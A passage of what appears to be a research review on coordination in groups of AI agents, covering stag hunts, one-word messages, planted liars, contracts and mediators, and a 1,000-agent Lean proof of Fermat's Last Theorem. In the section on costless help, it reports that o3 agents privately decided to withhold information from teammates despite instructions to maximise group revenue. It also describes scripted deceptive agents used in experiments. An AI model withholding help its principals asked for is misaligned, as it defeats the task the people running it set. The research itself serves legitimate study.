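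Lost information explains only some of the clinic's failures. In half of the scenarios, the facts about a patient arrived over several calls. In 57 percent of the cases where Opus 5 teams failed such a patient, the agent handling the case had all the facts by its last action. The agent often booked a later day to avoid moving someone else's appointment, a cautious choice that has little to do with doubt about other agents. Instructions to insist on a same-day visit, act on information from any caller and book before ending the call raised success from 70.5 to 95.3 percent for Opus 5, and from 65.3 to 91.8 percent for Sonnet 5. With these instructions, both models did better than their coordinators.

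The group orders and bookings failed mainly because messages arrived too late. In scenarios where a user wanted only a side dish from a shared food order, the agent placing the order had nearly always been sent the request, but had seen it by the time it paid in only 47 to 67 percent of cases. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed orders and bookings with a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read all its messages. Opus 5 then respected the request in 73 percent of these cases, compared with 46 percent when rerun without the rule. Letting only a lead agent check out made almost no difference (47 percent).

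### How to tell the causes apart

A team lead provides a plan, a ranking of the jobs and some assurance that others will follow the plan. If a team improves after gaining a lead, we can't tell which of these it had lacked. The same problem arises with a system such as *AECP* (2026), which checks programming agents' work against the commitments they have recorded. The checks should give teammates more reason to rely on a promise, but they also catch broken promises, so either effect could explain an improvement.

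A cleaner test would raise an agent's confidence in its teammates without changing the task. Suppose an experimenter pairs one AI agent with scripted teammates that always complete their parts. In half of the runs, the agent sees a true record of how reliably these teammates have delivered before, and in the other half it sees an irrelevant text of the same length. The teammates, tools, instructions and rewards are the same in both, and the record contains no facts that would help with the work. If the agent takes on more work that depends on others after seeing the record, then doubt about its teammates was holding it back.

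| Main cause of poor results | Likely effect of seeing the record | What should help more |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic uncertainty | The agent takes on more work that depends on others | – |
| Overhead | Little change | Fewer dependencies, or assigned subtasks |
| Lost information | Little change | Making agents disclose facts and read messages |
| Free riding or social loafing | The agent leaves more to the others | Different rewards, or a named owner for each task |

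The record's effect should also depend on team size. Suppose joint work is worthwhile if the chance that all the others deliver is at least 50 percent, and the record raises an agent's confidence in each teammate from 0.90 to 0.97. In a team of 4, the chance that all three others deliver rises from 73 to 91 percent, so the agent should join with or without the record. In a team of 16, the chance that all fifteen others deliver rises from 21 to 63 percent, so the agent should join only with the record. If the record helps equally in both teams, it is probably working in some other way, for example by making the prompt sound more encouraging.

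For the budget task, the record could show that the other agents have always cut their least valuable jobs when the budget was short. If the tested agent then made more cuts, that would suggest strategic uncertainty, while fewer cuts would suggest free riding or social loafing. An experimenter could also give separate copies of the agent the same information and ask how likely each teammate is to cut back. If those estimates are already high in teams of 16 and the agents still don't cut back, reassurance is unlikely to change that.

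## Remedies tested on groups of AI agents

The remedies tested on people either made players more confident in one another or reduced the confidence they needed. Researchers have tried several of the same remedies on AI agents, usually in groups of two to ten, though one team had a thousand agents work on a single proof. Only some of these experiments give agents a choice between a safe and a risky option. In the others, a remedy can work without overcoming any doubt about what the other agents will do.

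### One-word messages

The simplest remedy, letting agents send a message before they act, produced the largest improvement. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* tested it in a four-player stag hunt where each agent broadcast one non-binding word before choosing. The cooperation rate rose from 0 to 96.7 percent in groups of four different models, and from 52.2 to 100 percent in groups with two pairs of related models. The OpenAI models GPT-4o and o1-preview also never cooperated without messages and always cooperated when messages were allowed.

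El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026), in *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, used the same game for five rounds. Hunting stag earns an agent 10 if all four do it and nothing otherwise, while hunting hare always earns 3. An agent should therefore hunt stag if there is at least a 0.3 chance that all three others will do so, which requires a confidence of about 0.67 in each. With honest messages, agents hunted stag 98 percent of the time in the first round and 85 percent in the last. All four hunted stag in 77 percent of rounds. The benefit was therefore smaller than in the first experiment, and it declined slightly even though no agent lied.

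Nobody has reported how one-word messages work in much larger groups. If each agent did as its message said 98 percent of the time, independently of the others, these payoffs would justify hunting stag in groups of up to 60. At 95 percent, the limit would be 24.

*Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* also tried to teach cooperation through experience. Agents played up to three simpler games before ten rounds of a public goods game in which they could pay to punish one another. After each simpler game, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a strategic lesson, which the experimenters added to the agents' next prompt. Agents without this training earned 211.7 tokens on average, while those that played all three simpler games earned 153.6.

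The sequence began with short prisoner's dilemmas, and many agents concluded from the lessons that others would defect in the longer game too. When the experimenters replaced the lessons with neutral advice such as "Consider your options carefully", agents that had played the same games earned 251.1, so the lessons caused the harm rather than the games themselves. Cooper and Van Huyck found that people also carry lessons from one coordination game into another where they fit less well.

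The comparison between messages and training is unfair because the training led up to a game that rewards free riding. Messages were also less reliable in that game. When the organiser multiplied contributions by 1.6, messages raised the contribution rate from 48 to 71 percent, but average earnings fell from 184.4 to 127.5 tokens because other agents exploited and punished those that announced cooperation. When the multiplier was 4, every agent with messages contributed everything. With four players and an equal split, an agent then gets back a full token for each one it contributes, so it loses nothing by contributing. Training on a series of stag hunts with rising stakes would be closer to the remedy that worked for people.

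### Agents that can't hear everyone

El Mir and colleagues also limited which messages agents could read. In a ring, each agent read only its two neighbours' messages. In a star, one central agent read everyone's messages, and the others read only the central agent's. Only some groups knew about these limits. The table shows how often all four agents hunted stag.

| Who hears whom | Agents know the limits | Agents don't know |
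|---|---|---|
| Everyone hears everyone | 70% | 100% |
| Ring | 5% | 100% |
| Star | 0% | 80% |

The results make more sense if agents hunt stag because of what they hear from the others, which is how cheap talk should work when the problem is doubt about what others will do. Agents could send a word in every condition, so the ring should have done little harm if messages worked only by committing the sender.

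An agent in a ring misses only one of the other three agents' messages. If it trusts the two it hears, it should still hunt stag as long as the player it can't hear is at least 30 percent likely to do the same. But agents that knew about the ring hunted stag only 35 percent of the time. If they chose independently, the chance that all three others hunted stag was about 4 percent, so the agents' doubt about each other made hare the better choice. People who could see only their neighbours in a ring didn't clearly raise their minimum effort either.

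However, the comparison between the two columns is flawed because the experimenters also removed the number of players from the prompt for the groups that did not know about the limits. An agent in a ring, which reads only two messages, may then believe that it is in a game of three and has heard from everyone. Success also rose from 70 to 100 percent between the columns when every agent received all the messages, so some of the difference must come from the wording.

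Keeping agents unaware of what they can't hear worked here because the unheard agents were willing to hunt stag. It would leave agents exposed if one of the unheard agents wasn't willing.

### False messages and reversed actions

In another condition, El Mir and colleagues programmed one of the four agents to announce stag but always hunt hare. This made it impossible for the group to succeed, so the condition shows only how the other three reacted. They hunted stag 98 percent of the time in the first round, 43 percent in the second and 38 percent in the fifth. Because the liar never changed, hare was the right choice once they had seen it lie. Mixtral and DeepSeek, which usually switched to hare for good, earned 2.42 per round, while Qwen and Llama, which usually kept trying stag, earned 0.45.

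The liar gained nothing by deceiving the others, since choosing hare yields a payoff of 3 whatever they do. Aumann's objection about self-interested senders therefore does not apply, and the experiment is more relevant to faulty or hostile agents than to self-interested ones.

When one of the four agents hunted stag only half the time, its three partners could have averaged about 5 points per round by always hunting stag, which is more than hunting hare would have earned them. Instead, all four agents hunted stag in only 12 percent of rounds, and the three partners averaged 2.37 points, less than they would have earned by always hunting hare. Compared with full cooperation, the unreliable agent's own choices lowered each partner's average by about 5 points per round, and the partners' reactions lowered it by another 2.6.

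A model's tendencies can vary somewhat between groups. El Mir and colleagues classed GPT-4o as prone to switching in groups of four, but as persistent in groups of five and six that included a liar. An agent's response to betrayal may depend on which models are in the group, or how many.

Larger groups are more likely to contain an unreliable agent, but requiring fewer agents to cooperate offers some protection. Liu and colleagues ran five-agent stag hunts that succeeded if at least three agents chose stag. The success rate fell from 97 percent when one agent's choice was reversed to 12 percent when four were reversed. Later agents saw the reversed choices, which also counted towards the result.

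Most of that fall came directly from the experimenters' reversal of agents' choices. If all five agents choose stag and the experimenters reverse four of those choices, only one stag hunter is left. Judged by the agents' original choices, the threshold would still have been met 78 percent of the time. Under these payoffs, an agent needs a confidence of only 0.39 that each of the others will choose stag when three of five are enough, but 0.84 when all five are necessary.

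The 78 percent figure shows why experimenters should record what agents try to do as well as what happens. Reassurance can help agents that have lost confidence, but not agents whose intended actions aren't carried out. The figure does not show what undisturbed groups would have done, because the agents had already reacted to reversed choices earlier in the game.

### Seeing earlier choices

People in groups of six coordinated better when they could watch everyone's choices live. Ilami and Heydari tested a weaker form of visibility on AI agents in six games, including their ten-agent stag hunt, which requires unanimity. By default, each agent saw only its own history and an anonymous summary of the previous round. They then added up to 90 links, each of which let one agent see another's past choices. With all 90 links, every agent could see every other agent's past choices.

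They also compared four arrangements, each with 40 links. One concentrated links on a few hubs, one spread them evenly, one mixed them widely across the group, and one formed two clusters with a narrow bridge between them.

The number and arrangement of links made little difference in the stag hunt, because the agents already hunted stag together without any links. Ilami and Heydari included the game as a control for that reason. Seeing more did no harm to a group that was doing well, but the result doesn't show whether it would help a group that had failed. An experimenter could test this by making hare more valuable until groups without links start to fail, and then adding links.

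Judging by the other five games, visibility can also make results worse. Groups with more links did as well or better in the three games where copying others tends to serve the group, including the stag hunt, but worse in the three games with free riding or crowding. In the ordinary public goods game, groups did best with no links. Ilami and Heydari attribute this pattern to imitation. Agents that can see one another act more alike, so whatever behavior is common spreads. Imitation might also keep a weakest-link group at low effort once it has settled there.

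The evidence for this pattern comes from only one small model and six games. With three games on each side, even a perfect split would occur by chance one time in 20.

### Repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts

Agents don't need to trust a promise if something makes breaking it unprofitable. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four arrangements that can do this, using a prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game and two related two-player games. In all four games, selfish players do badly even when they are certain what the others will do, so these are social dilemmas, not coordination games. Six models played in different combinations, each instructed to maximise its own points.

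- In repetition, the same players meet again with a probability of 0.8 after each round, and they can see the last three rounds.
- In reputation, players change partners at random every round and see each new partner's recent record. One version also shows the records of that partner's earlier partners.
- A mediator is a program that can choose on a player's behalf according to a plan everyone knows. For example, it might cooperate for all the players if all of them delegate to it, and otherwise defect for those who did.
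- A contract sets payments between the players that depend on what each of them does.

In the experiment's prisoner's dilemma, players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets nothing. If a contract makes a lone defector pay the cooperator 2, each player earns 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever the other does. The agents proposed the contracts and mediators themselves and voted on which to use.

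The table shows average scores across the four games, where 0 means everyone defected and 1 means everyone cooperated. The last column comes from a simulation in which models that earned more became more common.

| Arrangement | Average score | After better-earning models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, with partners' partners | 0.23 | – |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | – |
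| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Tewolde and colleagues proved that cooperation can be an equilibrium under all four arrangements (for reputation, the proof assumes the fuller records), but universal defection remains an equilibrium too. An arrangement can therefore turn a dilemma into a coordination problem similar to a stag hunt, as repetition did in Skyrms's example. Reputation did worst of the four, and under it the agents mentioned uncertainty about the other players 58 percent of the time in their written reasoning.

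A good contract can make cooperation the best choice whatever the others do. In the public goods game, 94 percent of the contracts the agents proposed made cooperating at least as good as defecting in every case.

Tewolde and colleagues also ran a stag hunt as a baseline. Without help, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 regularly failed to find the better equilibrium. Every arrangement except contracts solved the problem for GPT-4o and the small Qwen model, even though contracts had been the most successful arrangement in the dilemmas. The researchers suspect that contracts are too complicated for weaker models.

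A mediator suits a stag hunt especially well. It can hunt stag for everyone if everyone delegates, and otherwise hunt hare for those who did. An agent that delegates then never earns less than it would by hunting hare, so it doesn't need to trust the others, even in a group of a thousand. The group can still miss the better outcome if one agent doesn't delegate. GPT-4o sometimes chose not to delegate, to "stay unpredictable", even after identifying delegation as the better choice.

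Contracts are harder to extend to large groups. Under the 1990 payoffs, a player who chooses 7 when someone else chooses 1 earns 60 cents less than by choosing 1. If 14 players choose 7 and one chooses 1, that one player earns 70 cents but would owe the others $8.40 in compensation. In a group of 1,000, the player would owe almost $600. The threat of such a payment could still deter agents whose owners can afford it, but it gives the others little protection if the owner can't pay or the agent made a mistake.

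### Help that costs nothing

Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, tested whether agents would cooperate when they had nothing to lose by it. Ten copies of one model worked for 20 rounds on tasks that each required four pieces of information, most of which other agents held. A public directory showed who had what. Agents could request and send pieces without limit, and a sender kept its own copy. Their instructions were to maximise the group's total revenue.

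An agent that sends information loses nothing if the recipient fails to use it, so strategic uncertainty gives it no reason to hold back. Yet several models did badly. To find out why, the experimenters automated one half of the exchange at a time. In one version, the system made every useful request, and the agents only had to respond. In another, the system answered every request truthfully, and the agents had to ask for the right information and submit the finished tasks. The table shows completed tasks as a percentage of the number a simple program completed.

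| Model | No help | Automatic requests | Automatic replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 |
| GPT-5 mini | 39 | 19 | 95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31 | 86 | 26 |
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash had trouble asking for information and using it, but it usually shared what it had. OpenAI's o3 worked almost perfectly when the system answered its requests, but it completed few tasks when it depended on other copies of itself to share information. In their private reasoning, o3 agents sometimes deliberately decided to withhold information. Across the eight models tested, general ability did not predict how well a group did.

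Yadav and colleagues attribute the low scores with automatic requests to unwillingness. That explanation is less convincing for o3-mini, whose agents answered 95 percent of requests when they made the requests themselves. Better requests should have helped a willing group, but automating them lowered o3-mini's output from 50 to 17 percent. The system asked every holder for every missing piece in every round, and the agents may have struggled with so many messages.

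Models that had struggled to carry out the work roughly doubled their output when told to request what they need, send what others ask for and submit finished tasks immediately. A 10 percent bonus for sharing helped the models that had withheld information. Hiding how many tasks the other agents had completed had mixed effects, apparently because it made some models less inclined to compete but deprived others of useful information.

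In the human experiments, a bonus compensated workers for a risk, whereas here it gave agents a reason to do something that had previously made no difference to their own payoff. The success of a small bonus here is therefore weak evidence that one would persuade agents to take a risk that could lower their payoff.

### A thousand agents on one proof

More agents can help when one member's success is enough for the whole group. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) gave agents without assigned roles a shared directory for exchanging findings. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzles, a team solved as many tasks as a group about four times its size whose agents worked separately, and this advantage grew with team size. Four agents working together also produced a 1,957-byte program for recognising handwritten digits, while the best of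 four separate attempts was 3,160 bytes. Separate attempts could still do better when computing power was limited or agents had no clear measure of progress.

In these tasks, one agent's failed attempt doesn't spoil another's breakthrough. A long mathematical proof is more demanding, because every necessary step has to be right. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Over 11 days, dozens of agents wrote 13 million lines in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

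Two months later, a team of 1,000 agents reproduced the result in 28.7 hours. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, explains how they worked. The agents ran an early version of Claude Fable 5.2 and received 60 statements to prove, ending with the theorem itself. One agent was the lead, told to divide up the work, and the other 999 were helpers. They claimed tasks, exchanged notes and recorded finished work in a shared database. They used a third as many tokens as the September team, and their proof was a seventh as long.

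This is strong evidence against any general limit on how many AI agents can work together. If agents could not coordinate in groups larger than a few dozen or a few hundred, a team of 1,000 could not have finished a project whose parts depended so heavily on one another. Size did cause one practical problem in earlier runs. When 100 agents shared a single machine, more than half of the runs ran out of memory, disk space or processing power, and the researchers had to stop or restart them. Giving each agent its own virtual machine solved this.

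But the run was not a weakest-link test, even though the proof needed every piece. If a helper failed to prove a statement, another could try, and Lean would reject a faulty attempt. If each attempt had a 90 percent chance of success, all 60 statements would be proved about 0.2 percent of the time with one attempt per statement, and 94 percent of the time with three independent attempts at each.

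The helpers also took little risk by relying on one another. They could use a checked result without trusting the agent that proved it, and the proof remained valid even if another agent failed. They had no safe alternative that would reward them for working alone. To turn the project into a weakest-link game, an experimenter would have to prevent agents from taking over failed tasks and offer each agent a smaller, certain reward for working alone.

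The September run is also a poor comparison for judging the effect of size, because that team used an older model, a specialised platform for dividing up proofs and some direction from a researcher. The 1,000 agents had neither the platform nor the direction, but they started with 47 results that the September team had already proved. Running the same model on the same 60 statements with 10, 100 and 1,000 agents, each on its own machine, would show how much the extra agents contributed. Varying the lead and the database separately would show which of them mattered. In *Worse Together*, a lead raised the scores of smaller teams that shared a computing budget.

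### Human remedies and their AI counterparts

None of these experiments added agents one by one to a group that had already succeeded. El Mir and colleagues used groups of two to six, but each group started at full size and included a liar. Agents also could not choose their partners. In *CoopEval*'s reputation setting, they could see a partner's record but had to play with whichever partner they drew.

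| Remedy that helped people | Closest test on AI agents | Result | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcing intentions | One-word messages among four agents (*Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, El Mir and colleagues) | Cooperation rose from 0 to 96.7%; all four hunted stag in 77% of rounds in the second experiment | Large groups |
| Advice that everyone receives | Explicit instructions to ten agents (Yadav and colleagues) | Output roughly doubled for models that struggled with the work | Advice to take a risk |
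| Watching others choose | Links to past choices among ten agents (Ilami and Heydari) | No clear effect, because groups already succeeded | Groups that are failing; live choices |
| Staying with the same partners | Repetition compared with changing partners (Tewolde and colleagues) | 0.59 with the same partners, 0.23 to 0.32 with changing ones | Large weakest-link groups |
| Higher bonuses | A 10% bonus for sharing (Yadav and colleagues) | Models that had withheld information shared more | Bonuses that offset a possible loss |
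| Binding proposals | Mediators and contracts (Tewolde and colleagues) | 0.70 and 0.80, compared with 0.07 without them | Groups of more than three |
| Raising the stakes in steps | Training on a sequence of games (*Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*) | Earnings fell by 27% | The same stag hunt with rising stakes |
| Limiting who depends on whom | Separately checked pieces of a proof, 1,000 agents (Martin) | The team finished in 28.7 hours | The same project with fewer agents |
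| Growing from a pair | Separate groups of two to six, each with a liar (El Mir and colleagues) | Says nothing about growth | Adding agents to a successful pair |
| Choosing partners | Visible records with random partners (Tewolde and colleagues) | 0.23 to 0.32 | Letting agents refuse a partner |
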